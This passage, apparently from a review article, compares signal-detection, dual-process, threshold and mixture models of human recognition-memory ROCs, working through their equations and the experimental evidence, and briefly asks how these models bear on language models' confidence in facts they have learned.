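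In their 2007 reply to Wixted, *Moving Beyond Pure Signal-Detection Models*, Parks and Yonelinas argued that the studies that can separate the two models support the dual-process one, and that people do not simply sum two graded signals. In an abstract from the same year, Wixted describes the literature comparing the models as "almost unanimous" in favour of signal detection theory. Both sides accept that recollected items can differ in strength. But Parks and Yonelinas hold that recollection fails completely for some studied items, and that when it succeeds it settles the answer regardless of familiarity. Wixted denies both claims. The near-chance second choices for word pairs remain hard for Wixted to explain, because a graded signal should usually leave some evidence for the right pair even when that pair is not the first choice.

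Evidence from amnesia supports Yonelinas less clearly than the symmetrical curves suggest. Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, describe a study that tested patients with hippocampal damage after different delays. Shorter delays gave stronger memories and a lower z-ROC slope. If the patients' curves become lopsided once their memory is strong enough, weak memory may explain some of the symmetry. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because healthy people with equally low accuracy have lopsided curves.

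### Why old items should vary more

Signal detection theory does not require old items to vary more than new ones. Unless that extra variance is explained, σ is only a parameter chosen to fit the curve, whereas the dual-process model derives the asymmetry from recollection. Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, describes the choice between the models as one between noise and information, because old items provide noisier evidence in the unequal-variance model and additional useful information in the dual-process model.

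Wixted's explanation is that study adds different amounts of strength to different words. Adding the same amount to every word would move the distribution up without widening it, but unequal additions do both. This is the encoding-variability hypothesis. Jang, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Three Tests and Three Corrections*, write the strength of an old item as its baseline strength plus the strength added at study. If these are independent, their variances add:

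σ²(old) = σ²(baseline) + σ²(added).

With a baseline standard deviation of 1, an old-item standard deviation of 1.25 requires an added variance of 1.25² − 1 = 0.5625, or a standard deviation of 0.75. If the mean gain is 1.5, as in the example, about two-thirds of words would gain between 0.75 and 2.25. That much variation is believable, given how attention wanders during a long list.

But words that already feel familiar may gain less from study than unfamiliar ones. Spanton and Berry allow for this by adding 2 × ρ × σ(baseline) × σ(added) to the equation, where ρ is the correlation between baseline and added strength. In the example, a correlation of −.375 would cancel the extra variance exactly and bring the slope back to 1. Jang and colleagues think some negative correlation is reasonable, but the hypothesis requires it to be too weak to cancel the extra variance.

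Koen and Yonelinas made the first direct test of the encoding variability explanation in 2010. In one condition, people studied 160 words for 2.5 seconds each. In the other, they studied 80 words for 1 second each and 80 for 4 seconds each. Koen and Yonelinas expected the mixed list to have more variable strengths and therefore a lower slope, but the slopes did not differ significantly. After they subtracted the estimated contribution of recollection, the slope in both conditions was close to 1. They concluded that the extra variance comes from recollection and familiarity, not from encoding variability.

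Jang and colleagues replied in 2012, as did Starns, Rotello and Ratcliff in *Mixing Strong and Weak Targets Provides No Evidence Against the Unequal-Variance Explanation*. Both replies objected that Koen and Yonelinas mixed two distributions, whereas the hypothesis is about adding two quantities. The sum of two normal variables is normal, so the z-ROC slope measures its spread. A mixture of a weak and a strong group is not normal, so the slope may not reflect its spread.

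Jang and colleagues also calculated how much the mixing should have mattered, using the 16 participants for whom study time made the most difference. The words shown for 1 second had a mean strength of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 1.39, and the words shown for 4 seconds had a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The variance of an equal mixture is the average of the two variances plus the square of half the distance between the means. That square is (0.47 / 2)², or 0.06, so the standard deviation of the mixture is only 1.42. Even if the slope had followed the standard deviation perfectly, it would have fallen only from about .71 to .70, so the experiment could not have detected encoding variability if it existed.

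Two further tests by Koen and Yonelinas seemed to be stronger evidence against the unequal-variance model, but Jang and colleagues found a problem in each. In one test, the model seemed to predict a slope of .70 for the mixed list, significantly below the observed .74. But a mixture produces a slightly curved z-ROC, so the slope of a line fitted to it depends on the range of criteria. When Jang and colleagues calculated the prediction over the same range as the data, the predicted slope was .74 and the observed slope was .75. Predictions for three other experiments were equally close.

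The last test used "remember" and "know" responses to predict each person's slope. The dual-process predictions correlated .56 with the observed slopes, and the unequal-variance predictions only .17. Jang and colleagues then repeated the procedure on data simulated from the unequal-variance model. The dual-process predictions still did better, with an average correlation of .47 against .15. One likely reason is that the method calculated the dual-process slopes from five points and the unequal-variance slopes from two.

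These corrections answered the objection to the unequal-variance model but did not show that encoding variability exists. Spanton and Berry tried to show that it does in three preregistered experiments with 40 participants each. They varied a variable continuously, following a normal distribution, instead of mixing two levels of it.

| What varied during study | Constant or nearly constant | Variable | Estimated σ, constant | Estimated σ, variable |
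|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per word | 3 seconds | 0.5 to 5.5 seconds | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Interval between distracting digits | 3.5 seconds | 1 to 6 seconds | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| How common the words were | Nearly equal | Rare to common | 1.41 | 1.43 |

In the first experiment, both conditions had the same average study time, and σ did not differ significantly. In the second, participants studied pictures while listening to spoken digits and judging whether the previous digit was odd or even. Irregularly timed digits should have made attention to the pictures vary more and so raised σ, but σ was significantly lower in that condition, and memory was weaker (a mean strength of 0.97 against 1.14). Participants also did worse on the digit task when the timing was irregular, so they may have had less attention to spare for the pictures throughout. The third experiment compared words of nearly equal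 frequency with words of widely different frequencies but almost the same average, and σ did not differ significantly.

The manipulations were too weak for these results to be strong evidence. In the first experiment, study time had an average correlation of only .05 with later confidence, so it explained about 0.25% of the variance in ratings. Removing its effect would lower a σ of 1.42 by roughly 0.002, which no experiment of this size could detect. The correlation for word frequency was −.10, which would correspond to a difference of about 0.007. Spanton and Berry acknowledge that the effects were small and do not claim to have refuted the hypothesis. They also point out that it is hard to refute because almost anything that affects memory could count as a source of encoding variability.

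They suggest that spread grows with average strength. People with higher estimates of d also had higher estimates of σ, with correlations between .42 and .84 across the six conditions. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because d is the intercept of the z-ROC divided by its slope and σ is 1 divided by the same slope, so an error in the slope shifts both estimates in the same direction. The suggestion also fits poorly with the constant slope that Ratcliff and colleagues found after longer and repeated study, although later experiments have found slopes that change with accuracy.

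Effects of changes made at the time of the test are harder to explain by encoding variability. Spanton and Berry review experiments in which speeding up responses, dividing attention during the test, restoring the original context or lengthening the delay changed the estimated σ, even though the words had been studied in the same way. The recollection account predicted these changes best. A defender of graded memory can answer that retrieval adds its own variation, which is a different hypothesis with some support from working-memory research. *Variable Stimuli and Tests Generate Variable Confidence*, a conference abstract, compares two colour-change tests with equal overall performance and concludes that the dual-process model wrongly attributes trial-by-trial variability to recollection. The working-memory estimates of recollection described earlier are open to the same objection.

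### Reading strength from a rating scale

Mickes, Wixted and Wais (2007), in *A direct test of the unequal-variance signal detection model of recognition memory*, tried to measure the spread without fitting a curve. In their first experiment, 14 people rated 150 old and 150 new words on a 20-point scale. The standard deviation of the ratings was 5.01 for old words and 4.14 for new ones, a new-to-old ratio of 0.826. The z-ROC slope from the same data was 0.833. Across participants, the two measures had a correlation of .83 in this experiment and .61 in another with a 99-point scale.

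Rouder and colleagues object that neither number measures the spread of memory strength. The slope cannot measure it because the ROC depends only on the order of the strengths. To show this, they start with normal distributions in which the ratio of new-item spread to old-item spread is 0.8. Exponentiating every strength changes the ratio to 0.11, and squeezing the strengths into a range from 0 to 1 changes it to 1.1, which means new items vary more than old ones. All three versions have the same ROC, so no amount of ROC data could distinguish them.

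Using ratings instead assumes that the step from 14 to 15 covers as much strength as the step from 4 to 5. Rouder and colleagues built a model in which old and new items have almost equal spread (a ratio of 0.99) but the criteria are unevenly spaced. It predicts exactly the same ratings as a model with normal distributions and a ratio of 0.8, and these predictions correlated .98 with the observed ratings. The agreement between each person's two ratios is not evidence for the assumption, because both ratios come from the same responses. In simulations where everyone had the same memory and criteria, the average correlation was still .77.

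In *Useful scientific theories are useful*, Wixted and Mickes (2010) grant that the ROC alone cannot identify the distributions. They argue from the match between the ROC and the ratings, which could easily have failed. They used the mean and standard deviations of the ratings to calculate the slope each candidate model would predict. Normal distributions predicted 0.826, close to the observed 0.833, but Rouder and colleagues' model predicted 0.751 and also did worse in two further experiments. It can match the data if the criteria are unevenly spaced in the right way, but that requires extra assumptions.

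One of Rouder and colleagues' objections is harder to dismiss. If strengths were normally distributed and ratings evenly spaced, the ratings should be normally distributed too, but those for old and new words were skewed in opposite directions. Wixted and Mickes attribute this to the limited range of the scale, which gives the same rating to all strengths beyond its limit, like a thermometer that records every temperature above 102°F as 102. In their simulation, ratings bunched similarly at the top of the scale, but a true ratio of 0.80 still gave ratings with a ratio of 0.82.

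Wixted and Mickes have the simpler explanation of the ratings, though Rouder and colleagues are right that its scale of strength is an assumption. The result has limited bearing on the dispute over thresholds. Wixted and Mickes acknowledge that it does not favour their model over the dual-process model or DeCarlo's mixture model, which also spread old items more widely. Decision processes can produce ROC patterns that researchers usually attribute to memory, so Starns looks for independent evidence in response times, using the diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two response boundaries. Before applying this method to memory, Starns tried it on judgements of number, where the experimenter could set the variability of the evidence directly.

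### A language model with unevenly learned facts

Some facts appear thousands of times in a language model's training data and others once or twice, so the strength that training adds should vary much more across facts than across words studied for equal times in a list. If this strength adds to the plausibility that an answer would have had anyway, Wixted's position predicts a straight z-ROC with a slope below 1 for separating learned facts from unlearned ones. The slope should approach 1 if researchers train a model on every fact equally often and in equally helpful contexts, and fall as they make the learning more uneven. The hit rate would keep falling towards zero as the false-alarm rate fell. With d = 1.5 and σ = 1.25, it would drop from .25 to .10 as the false-alarm rate went from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, whereas in the dual-process example above it fell only from .33 to .30. Partial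 knowledge should also appear at every level of confidence, so a model unsure of a novel's author would still do slightly better than chance on the author's nationality or century. A slope above 1 would be less of a problem than for the dual-process model, because it could arise if training adds most to the facts that were least plausible beforehand. If that negative correlation is strong enough, learned facts vary less than unlearned ones.

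## The case that confidence ratings hide discrete states

Yonelinas and Wixted both attribute the curve of a recognition ROC to graded evidence, which Yonelinas calls familiarity and Wixted calls strength. Bröder, Klauer, Kellen and others argue that the curve may come from the rating scale instead. For each word, a person may either know that it was on the list, know that it was not, or have no idea, and still use all six ratings over the course of the test. Memory could then be wholly discrete and still produce a curved confidence ROC.

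### The two-high-threshold model

Their standard model adds a second threshold to the high-threshold model described earlier. A person detects an old word as old with probability D(old) and a new word as new with probability D(new). Detecting a new word is less strange than it sounds, since people can be sure that their own surname was not on the list. Both thresholds are high, so people never detect a new word as old or an old word as new. When detection fails, the person has no information about the word and guesses "old" with probability g. This gives

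hit rate = D(old) + (1 − D(old)) × g

false-alarm rate = (1 − D(new)) × g.

These are the equations that Norris and Yonelinas used for working memory, with a blind guess in place of familiarity. Solving the second equation for g and putting it into the first gives

hit rate = D(old) + [(1 − D(old)) / (1 − D(new))] × false-alarm rate.

The ROC is therefore a straight line from (0, D(old)) to (1 − D(new), 1). If D(old) is .60 and D(new) is .30, the line runs from (0, .60) to (.70, 1).

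### How ratings bend the line

The model also needs a rule that turns each state into a confidence rating. The simplest rule gives every word detected as old a 6 and every word detected as new a 1, which keeps the ROC straight. But some people avoid the ends of a scale, some try to use every rating because the experimenter has provided it, and everyone presses a wrong key now and then. Suppose the three states lead to the following ratings.

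| Rating | Detected as old | Not detected | Detected as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (sure old) | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 (sure new) | 0% | 10% | 50% |

In a test with 200 old and 200 new words and the same detection rates as before, the person detects 120 of the old words and gives 72 of them a 6. Of the 80 undetected old words, 4 get a 6, so the hit rate at the strictest criterion is 76 / 200, or .38. None of the 60 detected new words gets a 6, but 7 of the 140 undetected ones do, for a false-alarm rate of .035. The table compares the full set of rates with those from the simple rule.

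| Accept ratings of | False-alarm rate, simple rule | Hit rate, simple rule | False-alarm rate, spread ratings | Hit rate, spread ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | .035 | .62 | .035 | .38 |
| 5 or higher | .14 | .68 | .14 | .59 |
| 4 or higher | .35 | .80 | .35 | .80 |
| 3 or higher | .525 | .90 | .585 | .90 |
| 2 or higher | .63 | .96 | .78 | .96 |

The simple rule gives five points on a straight line. Spreading the ratings lowers the left end of the ROC, because many detected words now fall below a strict criterion. It also moves the right end outwards, because some words that the person knows to be new now pass a lenient criterion. The result is a smooth curve whose z-ROC is almost straight and has the usual human slope of 0.80. Two normal distributions with that slope and an intercept of 1.13 would match all five hit rates to within about .015, although the example contains no graded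 memory.

Accuracy also rises gradually with confidence in this example. Of the words rated 6, 92% are old, compared with 67% of those rated 5 and 50% of those rated 4, because the higher ratings contain a larger share of detected words. Wixted and others had taken a similar rise in source memory as a sign that recollection is graded. One would also expect it if people were always certain of a recollected source but did not always give it the top rating.

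Malmberg (2002), in *On the Form of ROCs Constructed From Confidence Ratings*, showed that discrete-state models predict straight or curved rating ROCs depending on the strategy people use to respond. Several researchers, including Yonelinas, had assumed that the straight line these models predict for yes-or-no answers also holds for ratings.

This defence can explain too much. In the example, the old words provide five independent proportions (the sixth follows from the rest) and the new words provide five more. The discrete-state model has eleven adjustable numbers to fit these ten: two detection rates, two for the ratings in each of the two detected states, and five for the ratings of undetected words. The unequal-variance model has seven. One can nearly always find a set of rating habits that would produce the observed curve from discrete states, but the theory does not explain why people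 should have those habits. Researchers who favour discrete states have therefore looked for tests in which rating habits either do not affect the result or cannot vary freely.

### ROCs without ratings

Experimenters can avoid the rating scale by having people answer only "old" or "new" and changing how willing they are to say "old". They can change the base rate, so that 10% of the test words are old in one block and 90% in another, or pay more for hits in one block and more for correct rejections in another. Each block gives one point on the ROC. In the two-high-threshold model, only g changes between blocks and people always answer correctly for detected words, so the ROC must be straight.

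McAdoo, Key and Gronlund review the dispute over these binary ROCs in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*. In 2009, Bröder and Schütz ran three experiments with the share of old words set at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The two-high-threshold model fitted better than the signal detection model in all three, and the ROCs looked straight. Bröder and Schütz also fitted both models to data from 59 published experiments. The signal detection model fitted those data better overall, but the two-high-threshold model did not reliably fail.

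Dube and Rotello replied in 2012 that most of the published ROCs had only two points, which any line or curve of this kind can fit. The unequal-variance model did clearly better on those with three or more points. It also did better in two new experiments, in which people were told, sometimes falsely, what share of the words were old. Defenders of discrete states answered that the unequal-variance model is more flexible and so fits chance variation more easily. McAdoo and colleagues report that discrete-state models did better for individual participants once the comparison included a penalty for flexibility.

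Binary ROCs avoid the rating problem but are much less precise. Dube and Rotello's second experiment had 77 old words in each condition, so for one person a hit rate of .80 has a standard error of nearly .05. Two of the three equal-area curves tabulated earlier, the one with the wider signal and the one for the switch with guessing, differ by no more than .04 between false-alarm rates of .20 and .80. They differ much more at very low false-alarm rates, but it is hard to get people's rates that low. The method also assumes that memory stays the same from block to block. Someone who expects only one word in ten to be old may search memory less carefully, which would move a point off the line for a reason unrelated to thresholds.

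### Conditional independence

Another approach keeps the ratings but varies how well people learned the words. In a discrete-state model, more study makes a word more likely to be detected, but the rating depends only on whether it was detected. If a word is detected, having seen it four times rather than once has no further effect on the rating. Province and Rouder called this property conditional independence in 2012.

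It greatly reduces the freedom that made the rating argument hard to test. Adding a group of well-learned words to the example provides five new proportions but requires only one new number, their detection rate. The share of words with any given rating must then be a mixture of two fixed shares:

share rated 6 = D(old) × .60 + (1 − D(old)) × .05.

If the detection rate rises from .60 to .80, this share rises from .38 to .49, and the shares for the other five ratings must change in step with it.

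Province and Rouder varied how many times people studied each word and collected confidence ratings. They tested whether the ratings at every level of study could come from the same two distributions, one for detected words and one for guesses. Repetition mainly changed the proportion of ratings from each distribution, as the discrete-state model requires, and this model described the ratings better than a graded one. Their result is better evidence for discrete states than a good fit to a single ROC, because a graded signal should shift the ratings themselves as memory for the words gets stronger.

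Conditional independence may not hold for very strong memories. In 2015 Chen, Starns and Rotello made some words exceptionally memorable by repeating them and having people study them in several ways. The two-high-threshold model could not fit the ratings of these words and ordinary words together, but a signal detection model could. McAdoo and colleagues call this a possible violation.

### Confidence in missed words

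Kellen and Klauer reduced the assumptions further in 2015 by looking only at misses, the old words that people called new. In the two-high-threshold model, every miss is a failed detection, so people's confidence in rejecting these words cannot depend on how well they studied them. In the example above, raising the detection rate from .60 to .80 halves the misses, from 20% to 10% of the old words. But at both detection rates, 50% of the misses get a rating of 3, 30% get a 2 and 20% get a 1.

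Graded models predict that people will be less confident when they miss a well-learned word than when they miss a poorly learned one, because the well-learned word usually has more memory strength even when it falls below the criterion for "old". Suppose that weak and strong words have mean strengths of 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that people say "old" above 1 and give a rating of 1 or 2, the two most confident "new" ratings, below 0.5. Then 62% of the missed weak words would get a 1 or 2, compared with 42% of the missed strong words.

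Kellen and Klauer applied the test to published ratings from nine experiments, some with single words and some in which people chose between an old and a new word. The results favoured discrete states. According to a summary from the University of Basel, the method needs fewer extra assumptions than fitting whole ROCs because it checks a specific prediction for one part of the data.

The prediction still depends on an assumption about spread. If strong words also vary more than weak ones, as Spanton and Berry suspect, more of the strong misses lie far below the criterion. With standard deviations of 1.25 for the weak words and 1.5 for the strong ones, the predicted percentages in the example become 69% and 63%, a much smaller difference. A large enough spread for the strong words would reverse the difference. Finding no difference is therefore strong evidence against the equal-variance model,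 but weaker evidence against the model Wixted defends.

McAdoo and colleagues found that the result depends on the kind of new words in the test. In two experiments, people studied words once or three times and then rated old and new words from 1 to 6. Confidence in the misses varied with the amount of study, as graded models predict, when the new words were close in meaning to studied ones, such as "chair" after "table", but not when they were unrelated. McAdoo and colleagues suggest that people use graded evidence when the test is hard enough to require it and otherwise make a simpler all-or-none judgement. On that reading, the discrete pattern describes how people use their memories in an easy test, and the memories may contain more information than the ratings show.

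### Rankings and the low threshold

A ranking test that Kellen and Klauer had published a year earlier gave the opposite answer. People saw one old word with two or three new ones and ranked them from most to least likely to be old. The test measured how often the old word came second when it did not come first. If failed detection leaves no information, this share should be the same for weak and strong words. It was higher for strong words, as graded models predict, and McAdoo and Gronlund found the same with faces in 2016. The test builds on the second-choice method of Parks and Yonelinas, who also found graded evidence for single items.

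However, the ranking result rules out only high thresholds. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016), in *The ignored alternative*, revived a model that Luce had proposed in 1963 for detecting faint lights and sounds. In this low-threshold model there are still only two states, but a new item sometimes crosses the threshold too. Let q(old) and q(new) be the probabilities of crossing it. A cautious person rejects everything undetected and accepts only a share a of what they detect, so

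hit rate = q(old) × a

false-alarm rate = q(new) × a.

A less cautious person accepts everything detected and guesses "old" for a share g of the rest:

hit rate = q(old) + (1 − q(old)) × g

false-alarm rate = q(new) + (1 − q(new)) × g.

The ROC is two straight lines that meet at (q(new), q(old)). With values of .20 and .50, it goes from (0, 0) to (.20, .50) and then to (1, 1). This shape is hard to tell from a curve when there are only a few noisy points. Luce devised the model partly in response to a 1961 experiment in which Swets, Tanner and Birdsall used payoffs to change the answers of four observers looking for a visual signal. Their ROCs were curved, which clearly contradicted a single high threshold. Luce's two lines came reasonably close to the data except near the corner, where the data were rounder. Luce suggested that observers switched between cautious and less cautious answers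 within a block, which would cut off the corner.

The low-threshold model, in which each word is either detected or not, can also explain why old words that miss first place are ranked second more often after more study. For example, an old word might appear with two new ones, each of which has a .20 chance of crossing the threshold. People rank detected words above undetected ones and break ties at random. A strong old word that misses first place has often crossed the threshold but lost a tie with a new word, which usually puts it second. A weak one has more often failed to cross, which makes third place more likely. If the old word's chance of crossing is .50, it comes second in 56% of the cases where it is not first. If its chance is .80, that share rises to 70%.

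Kellen and colleagues fitted this model to the ranking data and to a set of binary ROCs, both of which had favoured signal detection theory over a high-threshold model. It did at least as well as the signal detection model with normal distributions. McAdoo and colleagues point out that, with three words to rank, the share of second places can't fall below 50% under the model, yet it did for 43% of the participants in one of McAdoo and Gronlund's experiments and 27% in the other. Some of these cases are probably due to chance, since the share can easily fall below 50% when a person has few misses.

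The contrast between ratings and rankings could come from differences between the participants, so a later experiment gave both tests to 118 students at the University of Oklahoma, using new words unrelated to the studied ones. Among the 68 students whose ranking data were suitable for the test, the old word was ranked second in 60% of the weak misses and 67% of the strong ones, which is strong evidence of a difference. In the rating test, the share of misses rated 1 or 2 was 68% for both weak and strong words across all the students included. Among the 48 with enough misses and a clear benefit from study, it was 65% for weak words and 62% for strong ones. Graded models predict a difference in this direction, but the statistical evidence for or against it was close to even. People evidently had some information about the words they missed in the ranking test, and the ratings may be too coarse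 to show it.

Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) ran a broader set of tests in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*. They derived observable consequences from five properties of signal detection models, including that evidence has no threshold and that the strength of one item does not depend on the strengths of the others shown with it. Their experiments supported signal detection theory and so favour graded evidence, whereas Kellen's 2015 test of missed words favours discrete states.

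The 2021 paper also reconstructs a yes-or-no ROC by another route, using the connection between yes-or-no answers, forced choices and rankings. Suppose, for example, that a person has to pick the one old item from a set of m. The person chooses correctly if the old item is stronger than all m − 1 new ones. If F is the false-alarm rate at a criterion equal to the old item's strength, each new item falls below that criterion with probability 1 − F. With independent strengths, the probability of a correct choice is then the average of (1 − F)^(m − 1) over all old items. Larger sets give more weight to the left end of the ROC, where the models differ most. The switch with 60% retrieval and two normal distributions with equal spread can both give 80% correct choices from two items, but from four items the switch gives 70% and the normal distributions 61%. Rating habits cannot explain such a difference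 because the task involves no ratings.

### From an internal state to stated confidence

A language model's stated confidence is also a learned mapping from an internal state to words. The model learns this mapping from text and from later training on how to answer, whereas people learn to use a rating scale from instructions and habit. Human writers introduce facts they know well with anything from "certainly" to "I think". If a language model reproduced this variety, its retrieved answers would come with several levels of stated confidence, and all-or-none retrieval would give a curved ROC, as in the example with six ratings. The opposite error is also possible. Models' replies do cluster on a few numbers, and if training has mapped many degrees of evidence onto those numbers, a graded signal could look like a small set of states.

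Token probabilities don't require the model to choose a confidence word, but they also depend on more than knowledge. A fully retrieved answer can still have a low probability if there are several good ways to phrase it. The two versions of Llama-3-8B that Cacioli compared might therefore differ in z-ROC slope because training changed how knowledge affects wording, not because it changed the knowledge.

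*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* also applies discrete-state models to ROCs, but for a human task closer to factual question answering, judging whether statements are true. People tend to believe statements they have seen before. The paper compares models in which repetition only makes people readier to say "true" with models in which it also makes them worse at telling true statements from false ones. Repetition in training data could affect a language model in either way, and both would change its stated confidence. If its retrieval is discrete, however, repeating a fact more often should make the model more likely to retrieve it, but should not raise its confidence once the fact is retrieved.

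## Why rival models fit the same curve

Even if confidence ratings followed memory exactly, the ROC might not identify the process behind them. The dual-process and unequal-variance models fit standard recognition ROCs almost equally well. When Yonelinas fitted both to the average curves from four experiments that Glanzer, Kim and colleagues published in 1999, the dual-process model explained 99.91% of the variance and the unequal-variance model 99.97%. Glanzer and colleagues objected that the dual-process model deviated significantly from the data in two of the experiments, but its predicted hit rate was never off by more than .01.

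Model mimicry occurs when one statistical model fits data that a different one generated. The rival models here mimic each other both approximately and exactly. If the mimicry is approximate, enough data in the right place will reveal the difference, but no amount of ROC data will do so if it is exact.

### The mixture model

DeCarlo's mixture model, from 2002, adds a third candidate. All memory is graded in this model, but studied words fall into two groups, for example because people paid attention to some words and not to others. Strength is normally distributed in each group, with the same spread as for new words, but one group has a higher mean. If a share λ of the studied words belongs to the strong group, then

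hit rate = λ × Φ(d(strong) − c) + (1 − λ) × Φ(d(weak) − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c).

The dual-process model is a special case of this. Suppose the strong group's mean is so high that every word in it exceeds any criterion a person would use. Then Φ(d(strong) − c) is 1, and the first equation becomes

hit rate = λ + (1 − λ) × Φ(d(weak) − c).

This is the dual-process equation, with λ in place of R and d(weak) in place of d′. The mixture model can therefore fit any curve that the dual-process model fits, and its extra parameter lets it fit others. Mathematically, all-or-none recollection is the extreme case of a graded memory that is much stronger for some words than for others. The unequal-variance model is not a special case of either the mixture model or the dual-process model.

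### Three accounts of one experiment

In *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009) fitted all three models to the pooled ratings of 33 students, who each rated 70 old and 70 new words on a six-point scale. The best-fitting values were as follows:

- Dual-process model: R = .27 and d′ = .50.
- Unequal-variance model: a mean of 1.08 and a z-ROC slope of .72, so old words have a standard deviation of 1 / .72 = 1.39.
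- Mixture model: 58% of the words in a group with a mean of 1.77, and the rest in a group with a mean of .05.

Putting these values into the equations gives the following hit rates.

| False-alarm rate | Dual-process | Unequal-variance | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | .93 | .92 | .92 |
| .50 | .77 | .78 | .78 |
| .20 | .54 | .57 | .57 |
| .05 | .36 | .34 | .34 |
| .01 | .29 | .18 | .17 |
| .001 | .27 | .07 | .05 |

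At false-alarm rates of .05 and above, the gap between the dual-process curve and the other two is never more than about .03. For one student with 70 old words, a hit rate near .55 has a standard error of .06, twice that gap. The gap grows to .11 at a false-alarm rate of .01 and .20 at .001, but human studies have almost no data at rates that low. At a rate of .01, a student who sees 70 new words would make less than one false alarm on average. Even in the averaged data tabulated earlier, the strictest criterion gave a false-alarm rate of .02 in one experiment and .08 in the other.

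Pooling the students' data makes small differences between the models visible. With 2,310 old words, the dual-process model deviated significantly from the yes-or-no data (chi-square 19.8 with 3 degrees of freedom), while the unequal-variance model (1.9) and the mixture model (2.1) did not. When each student was fitted separately, however, the dual-process model fit acceptably for 79% of them, compared with 94% for the unequal-variance model and 89% for the mixture model.

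The mixture and unequal-variance curves are close because the distributions behind them are close. The mixture has an overall mean of .58 × 1.77 + .42 × .05 = 1.05. Its variance is 1 plus the variance between the groups, .58 × .42 × (1.77 − .05)² = .72, which gives a standard deviation of 1.31. The group means are less than two standard deviations apart, so the groups merge into a single hump that looks much like one normal distribution with a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 1.39.

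The models behind these near-identical curves describe the students' memories very differently. In the dual-process account, the students recollected 27% of the words and found the rest slightly familiar. In the mixture account, they had learned 58% of the words fairly well and the other 42% hardly at all. In the unequal-variance account, words gained varying amounts of strength, with no separate groups. Anyone who used this ROC to estimate how many words the students really remembered could therefore answer 27%, 58%, or that the question has no answer, depending on the model.

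### Adding a forced-choice test

If one test cannot separate the models, two tests of the same memories might. Jang and colleagues also gave each student 140 pairs of words, one old and one new, and asked which word was old. If the student picks the stronger word, the unequal-variance model predicts

proportion correct = Φ( d / √(1 + σ²) ),

because the difference between the two strengths has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + σ². In the dual-process model, a student picks a recollected word for certain and otherwise compares familiarity, so

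proportion correct = R + (1 − R) × Φ( d′ / √2 ).

With the estimates above, both equations give .74. The mixture model gives .73, which was also the students' average score. The predictions are close because forced-choice accuracy equals the area under the yes-or-no ROC, and curves this close have nearly the same area. In 2002, Kroll and colleagues counted a correct prediction of this kind as evidence for the dual-process model. But Jang and colleagues found that even the equal-variance model, which fits yes-or-no ROCs badly, predicted differences in accuracy between students just as well as the others.

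In a stricter comparison in 2004, Smith and Duncan estimated each person's parameters separately from the two tests and checked whether the estimates agreed. For the unequal-variance model, strength estimated from one test explained 66% of the variance in strength estimated from the other. For the dual-process model, the figure was 31% for familiarity and less than 1% for recollection, so they rejected that model.

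Jang and colleagues showed that this test favours the model with the fewest parameters to estimate. They simulated students whose memories followed the dual-process model exactly and then applied Smith and Duncan's method. The dual-process estimates agreed poorly across the tests, with 49% of the variance explained for familiarity and 17% for recollection. The unequal-variance estimate of strength did much better, at 81%, although it came from the wrong model. Forced-choice ROCs are nearly symmetrical under all the models, so they contain little information about how much of a person's accuracy comes from recollection and how much from familiarity. This makes the dual-process estimates unreliable, so they agree poorly across tests even when the dual-process model is true.

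They instead fitted each model to both tests at once, with the parameters linked as the theory requires. To check that this method could identify the right model, they ran a model recovery test. They generated artificial data from each model, using the parameter values that fitted each real student, and then fitted all the models to those data. They scored the fits with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 per parameter to a measure of misfit, so lower is better. For the group as a whole, the model that had generated the data always had the lowest AIC.

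Recovery was less reliable for individual students. The table shows the share of simulated and real students for whom each model fitted best. The mixture model's weak group has a mean of zero here so that every model has two memory parameters.

| Source of the data | Unequal-variance fits best | Dual-process fits best | Mixture fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated from unequal-variance | 70% | 15% | 15% |
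| Simulated from dual-process | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| Simulated from mixture | 12% | 24% | 64% |
| Real students | 43% | 36% | 21% |

Even with 70 old words, 70 new words and 140 pairs per student, the wrong model fitted better for three or four out of ten simulated students. A comparison of a few individuals, or of a few language models with a similar number of answers, could easily favour the wrong account.

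For the real data, the unequal-variance model had the lowest AIC in both the new experiment and Smith and Duncan's, and Jang and colleagues concluded that it best accounts for the two kinds of test together. Smith and Duncan's data support this well, since the three models fitted best for 69%, 17% and 14% of participants, close to the 62%, 21% and 17% in data simulated from the unequal-variance model. The new experiment supports it less clearly, because its split of 43%, 36% and 21% does not resemble any of the simulated ones and all three models deviated significantly from the data. The students' memories may have differed in kind, or none of the models may be quite right.

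Which model is selected also depends on the penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative to AIC with a larger penalty, often failed to recover the true model. In simulations based on the new experiment, it selected the equal-variance model for data that the dual-process model had generated. Jang and colleagues chose AIC because it passed the recovery test, but they warn that this result may not hold for other models or even other data.

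The joint fits also directly test whether the strong memories have to be infinitely strong. Letting the strong group have a finite mean turns the dual-process model into the mixture model. This change did not significantly improve the fit to Smith and Duncan's data, but it did improve the fit to the new experiment. The threshold was therefore an acceptable simplification only in the first dataset.

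### Graded evidence can be rescaled without changing the curve

Rival models can mimic each other exactly because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC unchanged, a rule that *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) states in general form. *Latent mnemonic strengths are latent* illustrates this with new items whose strengths have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and old items whose strengths have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. With a criterion at .67, 25% of the new items and 74.5% of the old ones lie above it, which gives the ROC point (.25, .745). Replacing every strength x with eˣ moves the criterion to e^.67, or about 1.95, but the same items lie above it, so the ROC point does not change. The same is true at every other criterion.

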